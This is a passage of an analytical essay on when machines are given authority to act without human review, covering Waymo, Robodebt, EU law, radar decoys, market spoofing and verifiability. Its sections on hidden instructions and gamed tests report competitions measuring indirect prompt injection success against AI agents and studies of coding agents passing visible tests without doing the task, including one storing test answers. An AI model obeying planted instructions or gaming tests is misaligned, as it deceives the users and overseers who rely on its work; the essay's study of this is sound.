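Driverless taxis arrived earlier than they would have if machines received authority in order of signal clarity. The signals on a city street are often ambiguous, because a car must interpret cyclists, delivery vans, people who may or may not be about to cross, and police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and California allowed it to charge for them across San Francisco in 2023. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo operated in 15 American cities by November 2026. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that it was providing more than half a million rides a week.

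The cars sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Software decides, without human approval, when to brake, turn or change lanes.

Waymo's safety record is good. The company compares its cars with human drivers in similar conditions, and Sataua gives its figures for 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
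|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |

These are the company's own calculations, but insurance claims support them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars led to 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Against newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Deaths are still too rare to compare with confidence. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three in 270 million miles of human driving. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software, so older miles may not describe the cars now on the road.

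*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 56.7 million Waymo miles divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Intersections are among the most confusing places to drive, but they may be less confusing for a car that senses every direction at once. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore argue that the signal there was clearer than it seemed.

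### Maps, borders and remote help

Waymo also makes the scene clearer by mapping an area in detail before its cars arrive, including lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. The car can then compare what it senses with the map and focus on whatever the map doesn't contain, such as a person or a parked van. A driverless taxi therefore stores much of the background, unlike a radar-hunting weapon, which stores the signature of its target.

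Regulators decide where the cars may go. Until November 2025, Waymo's permit in Northern California covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then extended it to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. By then, officials had years of driving in the smaller area to judge by.

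A Waymo car can stop and request help from a remote employee when it cannot determine how to proceed. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 such stops in California between July and September 2026, about one every 200 miles. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in those months and had 201 collisions, including very minor contact. The collision rate, 6 per million miles, was the lowest in the seven quarters with comparable figures.

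Remote help only works if the car can detect its own uncertainty. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The car may have detected the patrol vehicles correctly but failed to identify what they were doing.

On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets, though it said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The company had already suspended freeway rides in May for similar reasons and had begun restoring them in late July. ABC7 News reports that Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars entered freeway work zones at least 13 times.

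Many of the known failures occurred where the road no longer matched what the car had reason to expect. A map is least useful where workers have moved the lanes. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists other recalls over flooded roads, stopped school buses, and collisions with chains and gates. It adds that two federal agencies are investigating Waymo's software after a car struck a child near a school in January. The freeway ban gives some support to the weak version of the hypothesis, because California withdrew permission only on roads where the cars had repeatedly misread the scene.

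However, Waymo's expansion from city streets to freeways is evidence against the hypothesis. A freeway has no crossings and normally no pedestrians, so it is usually a simpler scene than a city street. Yet Waymo offered driverless rides on San Francisco's streets for more than two years before it began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. The greater danger of errors on freeways explains this order better. A car at 65 miles an hour has almost seven times as much kinetic energy as it does at 25. A car that can't interpret a situation on a side street can usually stop and wait for advice, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous.

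Cruise, a Waymo rival owned by General Motors, shows how much permission to run driverless cars can depend on something other than the driving scene. The two companies' cars drove on the same streets with similar sensors. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the accident. California State Assembly staff list Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

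Money and time clearly mattered too. Google started the project in 2009, 11 years before it opened driverless rides to the public, and its parent company committed another $5 billion in 2024. The reward for removing the safety driver is unusually large, because a taxi with one has all the costs of an ordinary taxi and a more expensive car. Waymo spent much of the money on better sensors, maps and testing to make an unclear scene clear enough, so treating investment and a clear signal as competing explanations would be misleading.

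The strong version is still hard to defend. Driverless trains fit it, since they run on fenced tracks where almost nothing should be in the way, and the first driverless urban lines opened in the early 1980s. But a chest X-ray doesn't move, and a program could take a minute to study it, yet American regulators allowed cars to drive themselves through crowds while radiology programs still mostly needed a doctor.

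California is now making one part of the scene easier for machines to interpret. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let emergency officials send companies the boundaries of a temporary no-go zone. Driverless cars already inside must leave, and others must stay out. A car that receives the boundaries no longer has to work out what a fire engine parked across the road means. If road crews sent the same kind of message and the DMV then lifted its ban, that would be good evidence that a clearer signal can lead regulators to permit autonomy.

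### Exact incomes and false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme used some of the cleanest data a government has. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, which works out to roughly A$4,000 each.

Australian welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office held the total that each employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The welfare department's software compared this total with the income people had reported while on benefits. If the two didn't match, it sent them a request to explain the difference, sometimes many years after the payments. When they didn't reply or had no old payslips, it calculated a debt as if they had earned the annual total evenly over 26 fortnights.

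Suppose a woman earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would average her annual income of A$19,500 to A$750 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, it would calculate an overpayment of A$325 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The resulting debt would be A$4,225, even though the figures from both the woman and the tax office were correct.

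The annual total was exact, but it could fit many patterns of fortnightly income, and the law required the actual one. The total therefore wasn't enough to establish whether someone owed a debt. The software averaged it anyway, on the assumption that income was the same each fortnight. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who gave expert evidence on the scheme, had warned about the averaging in 2017. He recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

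A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). It also found that the method was inaccurate and did not follow the law on calculating income. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the scheme effectively reversed the burden of proof, because people had to show that they did not owe the money. The commission heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

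Robodebt, like the landmine, is a counterexample to the hypothesis, because the machine received authority even though its signal was ambiguous. Annual income can't show whether someone was overpaid. The records were exact, so Robodebt would seem to support the hypothesis if we looked only at the format of the data.

It also suggests changing the hypothesis, because officials may hand over decisions when the signal *looks* unambiguous to them, whether or not it is. Numbers from the tax office seem more certain than a blurred photograph. If they do delegate on appearances, the hypothesis could be right about when people delegate but wrong to imply that it is safe to delegate then.

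Saving labour was at least as strong a motive. The department had identified 866,857 possible overpayments, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. Its staff had been investigating about 20,000 cases a year, so they would have needed about 43 years to investigate all the possible overpayments. At its peak, the automated system started about 20,000 cases a week. As with mines, most of the harm from mistakes fell on people whose losses did not appear in the institution's accounts.

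More human involvement would not necessarily have prevented it, because a reviewer who applies the same wrong rule will approve the same debt. In the 2015 pilot, before the online system opened, staff worked on the cases by hand and also used averages. Members of the tribunal that heard appeals were free to question the rule, and they rejected averaging in many cases. But the department did not apply those decisions to everyone else, so the scheme continued until 2019.

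The government reduced the averaged debts to zero in 2020, so it could undo the mistake financially. The consequences lasted much longer for the people involved, including the officials. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC 2026) published a report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.

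### What European law requires

European law limits automated decisions according to how they affect people. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Refusing a loan or cutting a benefit would normally count, but recommending a film would not.

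There are three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, or if the person has given explicit consent. In both cases the person can demand that a human review the decision, and can contest it. The third exception is for decisions that national or EU law authorises, as long as that law suitably protects people's rights.

A decision still falls under Article 22 if the employee who signs it never disagrees with the software. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the lender relies on it heavily.

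The European Commission has proposed loosening these limits. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the plan would replace a general ban with rules that make automated decisions easier. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states dropped the change from their first compromise text. They agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). As of the next day, the European Parliament had not settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so Article 22 still applies in its original form.

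Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to design them so that a person can supervise them effectively. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it, and should be aware of the temptation to trust it too much. Generally, this means that a person must monitor the system but doesn't have to approve each decision. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a suspect's face out of a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have confirmed it.

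None of this applies yet. A law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives examples of what each of the two main dates covers:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| AI used in employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
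| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Neither article mentions how clear the signal is, so a decision based on perfect records needs the same safeguards as one based on a guess if the effect on the person is the same. Article 14 might not have applied to Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as a rule to divide a number by 26. Article 22 covers automated decisions of any kind, including those made by such software.

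German administrative law fits the hypothesis better. Since 2017 it has allowed public authorities to fully automate a decision only if another law permits it and officials have no discretion or room for judgment. This reserves full automation for cases that have one right answer. But a benefit debt also has one right answer once the person's income in each fortnight is known. A rule about discretion would not have stopped Robodebt unless someone had also checked that the software was using the right income.

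## What happens when the signal is faked

A radar crew that wants to survive has a strong reason to mislead an anti-radar weapon, and it controls the signal the weapon looks for, whereas the tax office had no reason to send false figures to the Robodebt software. This is the most serious objection to the premise that misidentification is rarest where objects carry exact signatures, because a signature may be exact only while nobody gains by faking it.

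The objection has five steps:

1. A machine with delegated authority acts on whatever matches its signature.
2. Anyone who can produce or suppress the signature can therefore influence what the machine does.
3. This influence is worth more when no person checks the machine's choice.
4. If a fake costs less than it gains, people will make more fakes.
5. The machine then makes more mistakes than it made in the tests that earned it the authority.

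People fall for fakes too, so removing the human reviewer may not make faking much more rewarding. Maurin (2026) recalls in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that in January 2025 a soldier in a Ukrainian command post radioed for help, pretending to be in a trench that Russian troops might already hold. Two minutes later, Russian soldiers came out to check, revealing their presence. But a machine tends to react the same way every time, so a fake that works once will probably keep working until someone changes the software.

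Hiding a signal, imitating it and flooding the channel cause different kinds of trouble. Hiding makes a machine miss targets but doesn't make it hit the wrong ones. Imitation lowers precision, the share of matches that are real targets. Suppose a seeker finds all 10 enemy radars in an area and wrongly matches one of 1,000 harmless transmitters. Its precision is 91 percent. If the enemy adds 10 convincing decoys, precision falls to 48 percent, although the seeker is no worse at rejecting harmless transmitters. Flooding uses up ammunition or attention, and it can succeed even if the defender eventually recognises every fake.

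### Radars that fall silent

RAND's *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (2002) concludes that NATO never fully neutralised Serbia's air defences in the 1999 air war. In the full article, defence analyst Benjamin Lambeth contrasts this with the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi crews switched on their radars nearly 100 times in the first four hours and the coalition fired more than 500 HARM anti-radar missiles within a day. By the sixth day, Iraqi radar emissions had fallen by 95 percent.

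Serbian crews expected HARM attacks, so they moved their missile batteries around and transmitted for only about 20 seconds at a time. Switching off didn't make them safe, because a HARM keeps flying towards a radar's last known position, according to *Dealing With Air Defenses* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. But NATO fired at least 743 HARMs and could confirm the destruction of only three of Serbia's roughly 25 mobile SA-6 batteries. These numbers don't give a success rate, because the HARMs also had other targets and well over half were fired pre-emptively, without waiting for a radar to transmit.

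Because the Serbian crews transmitted less, their missiles were guided less accurately, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They fired more than 800 missiles and shot down two aircraft, although jamming and towed decoys also helped keep NATO's losses low. Still, McLaughlin notes in *Hostile Airspace*, a US Air Force history, that Serbia fired as many missiles on the last day of the war as on the first.

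Something similar happened in Ukraine. In September 2022, The National quoted the airpower researcher Justin Bronk as saying that HARMs had apparently destroyed several Russian radars. Bronk later said that Russian crews had quickly adapted, according to RUSI's *Ukraine's pilots are flying high-risk 'wild weasel' missions*. They now switch off their radars and move when a HARM is coming, which saves the radars but gives Ukraine a short window to get other missiles past them.

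A pilot normally chooses a HARM missile's target, so both wars provide evidence about the reliability of the radar signal rather than about delegating authority to the weapon. Switching off a radar to hide it may even strengthen the case for autonomy in a weapon like the Harpy, which can wait for the radar to come back on, because a long wait is less practical for a person to supervise.

### Decoys that transmit

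A decoy that transmits threatens the premise more directly, because it gives the weapon a false target. During the Kosovo war, a Serbian air-defence brigade ordered an officer to visit three decoy sites and switch on radar imitators, according to the newsletter bmanalysis. The United States has devices called threat emitters that also imitate radar. If Russia destroyed one in Ukraine, it would probably have used ammunition on a decoy and missed a real threat, as Popular Science's *Ukraine could use ‘threat emitters’ to trick Russian pilots* points out.

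In November 2026 the Estonian company Clarum presented a decoy called Mockingbird. According to Clarum, it can reproduce signals between 30 megahertz and 40 gigahertz, including those of radars, missile launchers and command posts (Safronov, 2026, *Mockingbird vs. Russian Intelligence*). Such a decoy should work better against a seeker that checks only frequency than against one that also compares the width and timing of the pulses, because it has fewer features to copy.

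Clarum says experienced Russian drone operators can recognise decoys that don't transmit. But two American air-defence officers say in a Modern War Institute article that Ukraine's Patriot crews strictly limit their real radars' emissions. This makes their painted wood and metal copies more plausible, because the real radars are often silent too. Soldiers also stay near the copies and move them so that they look occupied. By May 2025 Russia said it had destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and it claimed as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven by October and was still using Patriots to defend itself.

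These decoys mainly have to fool people watching poor-quality video. In Kosovo too, decoys multiplied as the Serbs tried to attract NATO's bombs, according to a pilot who saw it happen and wrote about it for NDU Press (2019). Handing a decision back to a person is therefore not a reliable defence against fakes.

Russia also uses decoys to flood Ukraine's air defences. Its Gerbera and Parodiya drones carry a lens that reflects radar strongly, so they look like armed Shaheds on radar. Maurin cites media reports that such decoys made up half the swarms. At that rate, a defence that shot at everything resembling a Shahed would waste half its shots, however precisely its radar tracked them. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

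Ukraine responded partly by making it cheaper to shoot down a decoy by mistake. Its Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, which may be less than the cost of building the decoy. Under the rule for acting without review, a lower cost per wrong action can make up for lower precision. But decoys still use up interceptors and operators' time. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, also thinks armies should aim their deception at automated recognition software, but he says its effect on such software is unproven.

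### Orders placed to be cancelled

In financial markets, people fake the intention to trade. Other traders' programs treat a buy order as a sign that demand is rising. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader plans to cancel, so that those programs react to demand or supply that doesn't exist. The US Congress banned it in futures markets in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

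Michael Coscia, a futures trader, had a programmer build two programs for this purpose. Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the judgment on his appeal, describes one round of trading in copper:

1. Coscia offered five contracts for sale slightly above the market price.
2. He placed much larger orders to buy, at rising prices. The price rose, and he sold the five contracts.
3. He then placed an order to buy five contracts at a slightly lower price, and offered 184 for sale to push the price down.
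4. He bought the five contracts and cancelled the large orders.

The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011, Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", which the programmer took to mean provoking a reaction from other algorithms.

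As in the Flash Crash, the exchange's computers read the orders correctly. Coscia argued that the orders were real because anyone could have traded against them while they were open. Leaving them open did carry some risk, since the large orders were at times worth up to $50 million. But his programs cancelled them after a few milliseconds or as soon as someone began to fill them. On the Chicago exchange, other traders filled about 36 percent of his small orders but only 0.08 percent of his large ones. The court held that the scheme was deceitful because he placed the large orders intending to cancel them.

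The same records that other programs relied on helped convict Coscia. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel notes that only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of other high-frequency traders'. It adds that statistics alone might not be enough for a conviction, and that the court also relied on the programmer's testimony. Coscia was sentenced to three years in prison.

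Most individual losses were small. One firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, though another put its total losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some traders left the market because of what he did, which is the clearest example here of people taking back authority from machines after a deception. But automated systems' share of futures trading kept rising in the following years.

### Hidden instructions

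An AI agent has to read emails, web pages and files written by strangers. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in that text, hoping the agent will obey it as if it came from the user. The agent can read the text correctly and still be wrong about whose instructions it should follow.

Two public competitions measured how often such attacks succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people to make 22 models break their rules. Attacks through outside text succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks addressed directly to the agent. This fits the objection, because the agents were easier to mislead through material they needed for their work.

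Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested 13 models with 272,000 attack attempts from 464 people. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two competitions used different tasks and definitions of success, so the lower rates don't establish that agents became safer. Newer models may do better, but more capable models were only slightly harder to fool.

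Even a 0.5 percent success rate can be a problem if attackers can easily try many times. With 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent. But Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually know much less.

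Because an attacker needs to conceal the attack, a user who reads only the agent's final reply may notice nothing, and the full record of the agent's actions is often too long to check. Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop therefore removes more protection against attempts to deceive the agent than against its ordinary mistakes.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Coding agents can themselves fake the signal. If a program is too long for anyone to read, its owner may accept it because it passes the tests. An agent can then get a program accepted that passes the tests without doing what the owner wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

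Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself, while the researchers kept back other tests that combined the same features. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or filtering, and a hidden one might require both at once. The measure was

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

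Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its attempts. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, but all of them had some gap. Gaps were larger for larger programs. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. The visible tests were therefore least informative for large programs, which are also the hardest for a person to review.

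Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. An honest but incomplete attempt would also tend to produce features that work separately but fail together. In at least one case, though, the agent had clearly stored answers to the tests instead of writing a working program. Whether the agent cheated matters for blame, but an owner who merges the code because it passed is equally mistaken either way.

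*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) looked for more explicit cheating on programming problems and found it in both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. A second AI model that judged the solutions was very good at catching clear cases, and hidden tests added little. This doesn't necessarily contradict *SpecBench*, whose hidden tests checked how features worked together, which the visible tests did not. More tests like the visible ones would probably have revealed much less.

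### Which replies have worked

Defenders of the premise can reply that faking is costly, that people can authenticate or cross-check signals, and that the law can punish fakes. Each reply works in some fields and fails in others:

| Deception | Cost to the deceiver | Does authentication help? | Can the law punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent radar | Loses the use of the radar | No | No |
| Transmitting decoy | Equipment that the enemy may destroy | Only to rule out friendly forces | No |
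| Spoofed orders | Small risk that someone fills them | Only to trace the sender | Yes |
| Hidden instructions | Very little | Partly | Only if someone finds the attacker |
| Gamed tests | None | No | No |

Deception has been hardest to sustain for radar crews, because they can't use a radar while hiding its signal. It is easiest with hidden instructions, since text takes almost no effort to write.

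Authentication works where honest senders want others to recognise them. A friendly aircraft can answer a coded query, and a shopper can sign a payment mandate, but an enemy radar won't identify itself truthfully on request. Authentication wouldn't have stopped Coscia either, because his orders really came from him. An agent could accept commands only from its authenticated user, but it would still have to read unsigned emails and web pages, whose contents might influence it.

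Cross-checking is more widely useful because a deceiver has to fake several things at once. If a decoy fools a radar seeker half the time and a camera a fifth of the time, and the two err independently, it fools both a tenth of the time. Requiring both to agree also means missing more real targets. If the seeker recognises 95 percent of real radars and the camera 90 percent, a weapon that requires both will recognise about 86 percent. Hidden tests for code work on the same principle, as long as they check something the visible tests don't.

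The law has worked best in markets, where exchanges record every order and who sent it. Coscia's conviction shows that a spoofer can be caught under the ban, but one case can't show how many others the ban deterred. In war, decoys are generally lawful.

### What happened to the machines' authority

Deception has mostly led people to add safeguards while keeping the machines. The United States began work on a smarter HARM in 1997, and Cole (1999) wrote in *Electronic Weapons* that Kosovo had shown the need for it. *Electronic Warfare*, a later US government report, says that the Navy was working to make HARM more effective. Lambeth reports that an Air Force general also called for ways to find missile batteries without relying on their radar emissions. That would mean looking for the batteries themselves, which are harder to recognize. Deception can thus push designers away from the clearest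 signal and towards one that is less clear but harder to fake.

Interference can also lead to more autonomy, as with the drones that finish an attack after losing their pilot's link. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that jamming over Kyiv stops drones that rely on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still hit the city.

In futures markets, programs kept their authority, and at least one person was legally punished for deceiving them. It is too early to tell whether software agents will keep theirs. The organisers of the 2026 competition gave AI companies the successful attacks on their models to help make the models more robust, which again adds a safeguard rather than withdrawing the agents' authority.

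If a clear signal were the main reason for letting machines act alone, we would expect people to have withdrawn that permission when fakes made the signal less reliable. They rarely did, which counts against the strong version of the hypothesis. The weak version is easier to defend, because many of the safeguards are meant to make the signal trustworthy again.

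## Other explanations: checkable results, speed, stakes and law

A machine that sometimes mistakes a fake for its target can still work unsupervised if people find and undo its errors quickly. Autonomy may therefore come first where people can easily check the results instead, whether or not the machine can recognise its target before acting.

Recognizing a target comes before the action and checking the result comes after it, and a task can allow one without the other. An anti-radar missile may identify a radar perfectly, but when the signal stops, nobody can be sure that the missile hit it. A program that solves sudoku by guessing fills in a square without first identifying the right digit, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two.

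### Verifier's law

The best-known version of this idea comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). Wei notes that some answers, such as a sudoku solution, are much easier to check than to find. Others, such as the sum of two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work either way. A few are harder to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

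Verifier's law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions that make training easier:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, and not just pass or fail them.

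The reason is that a model in training repeatedly makes an attempt, receives a score and adjusts slightly. A fast check allows more adjustments in the same time, and an accurate check makes each adjustment more likely to be an improvement.

Wei points out that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Wei also says, a benchmark that nobody could score quickly would hardly have become popular. The solved benchmarks would therefore be mostly checkable even if AI were just as good at uncheckable tasks.

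Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI will learn to do well, because it determines how much an AI can "practice" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The practice environment must let the AI start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic score for each.

### From training to permission

Both versions are about capability. Delegating authority to a machine also requires that the check work while the machine is in use and come before a mistake does lasting harm.

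Breast screening meets Wei's conditions fairly well in training, because developers can use old mammograms from women whose later diagnosis they know. But when the software reads a new mammogram, it may be months before anyone knows the right answer. Developers can also restart a simulated drone after each of thousands of crashes, but they can't undo the damage when a real drone hits the wrong lorry.

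Where the check does work in time, it can replace approval. If a machine acts first and something checks the result afterwards, the average loss per action is

cost of the check + (1 − precision) × [share caught × cost of undoing + (1 − share caught) × cost of a wrong action]

Suppose a machine is wrong half the time, each lasting mistake causes a loss of 100, and approval by a perfect human reviewer adds a loss of 1 per action. With no check, the average loss is 50 per action. Now suppose an automatic check adds a loss of 0.1 per action and catches 99% of mistakes, and undoing each caught mistake adds 0.5. The average loss falls to about 0.85, which is less than the loss from human review. The machine should therefore act alone, even though its signal is no better than chance.

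If nobody can undo the mistakes, the same check only adds to the loss, which comes to 50.1. Checkable results and reversibility therefore limit the loss only in combination. When both are present, a machine can misidentify things constantly and still do little damage, which undermines the premise that misidentification is the main harm of acting without review.

### A proof that nobody could read

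Computer-checked mathematics is the purest case of a checkable result. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and source code, without a paper. The code was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

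The code ran to 17 million lines. Someone who read a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it. Yet mathematicians who work with Lean certified the proof the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had examined it carefully.
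2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own computers.
3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that one independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Two of the checking programs come with a proof that, assuming standard set theory, they can never accept a false proof.

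People had to use judgment mainly about the theorem's statement, which is short enough to read. If it had been subtly wrong, the computers would have correctly verified a proof of the wrong theorem, just as a shop's test can enforce the wrong discount. The approval that matters here still came from human experts, who vouched that a few lines of code matched what Riemann meant.

Once the theorem was stated, nobody had to recognise a good step in advance. An AI searching for a proof can pursue thousands of bad ideas, because the checker rejects them and each takes only computing time. Lean's symbols are perfectly exact, as defenders of the hypothesis could point out, but so are share orders, and exact text does not show which move will succeed in either case.

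The proof shows that people will accept a machine's work unread if the check is good enough. It is less useful for predicting what they will let machines do in the world, because a false proof injures nobody and mathematicians can withdraw it. Some kinds of acceptance also take longer. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), five days after the release there was still no complete explanation for human readers, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, had not recognised the proof.

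### What checking costs

Most work doesn't come with a Lean checker, so someone has to pay for checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this expense. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

wage of the checker × time until the outcome is known ÷ experience of the checker

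In the model, a task is safe to automate only if the machine costs less than a worker's wage and verification costs less than the budget for it. People don't need to understand how the machine works as long as they can verify its output. The paper's examples of easy verification are protein structures and mathematical proofs. Its examples of hard verification are thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could detect its long-term effects, and the mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash.

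The formula gives delay a lot of weight. If a compiler reports an error in one second and an investment in a start-up takes five years to prove itself, the investment is, by this measure, about 158 million times as hard to verify. Catalini and colleagues justify this by arguing that the person who approved the investment remains responsible for it the whole time. That seems too strong, because waiting takes little work. A bank may learn weeks later that it blocked an honest payment, but it only has to answer one phone call to find out. Delay does more damage by letting mistakes pile up. If a fault takes a month to appear, a machine that acts 1,000 times a day will act 30,000 times before anyone notices.

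Catalini and colleagues observe that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they can check in seconds. This supports checkability as an explanation of what comes first. But in their model, autonomy can also extend to tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms deploy machines there if their own expected losses are smaller than the cost of checking. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for MIT's business school, Catalini gives the 2010 Flash Crash as an example of what can follow.

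Nobody has yet tested this theoretical model against records of which tasks firms delegated and when. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) reaches a compatible result using a different approach. If checking costs the same amount every time, as it roughly does with software tests, that cost determines whether to delegate at all but doesn't affect the best terms to offer an agent.

Firms can cut the cost by having one AI check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that two similar systems will tend to miss the same mistakes. In the example of the machine that is wrong half the time, suppose the automatic check catches only 90 mistakes in 100 because it is too similar to the machine. The average loss then rises from 0.85 to 5.3, and asking a person is once again cheaper.

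### No time to ask

Speed is a simpler explanation. A person cannot approve an action that must be finished before they can understand what they are approving, so machines act alone where waiting for approval would defeat the purpose.

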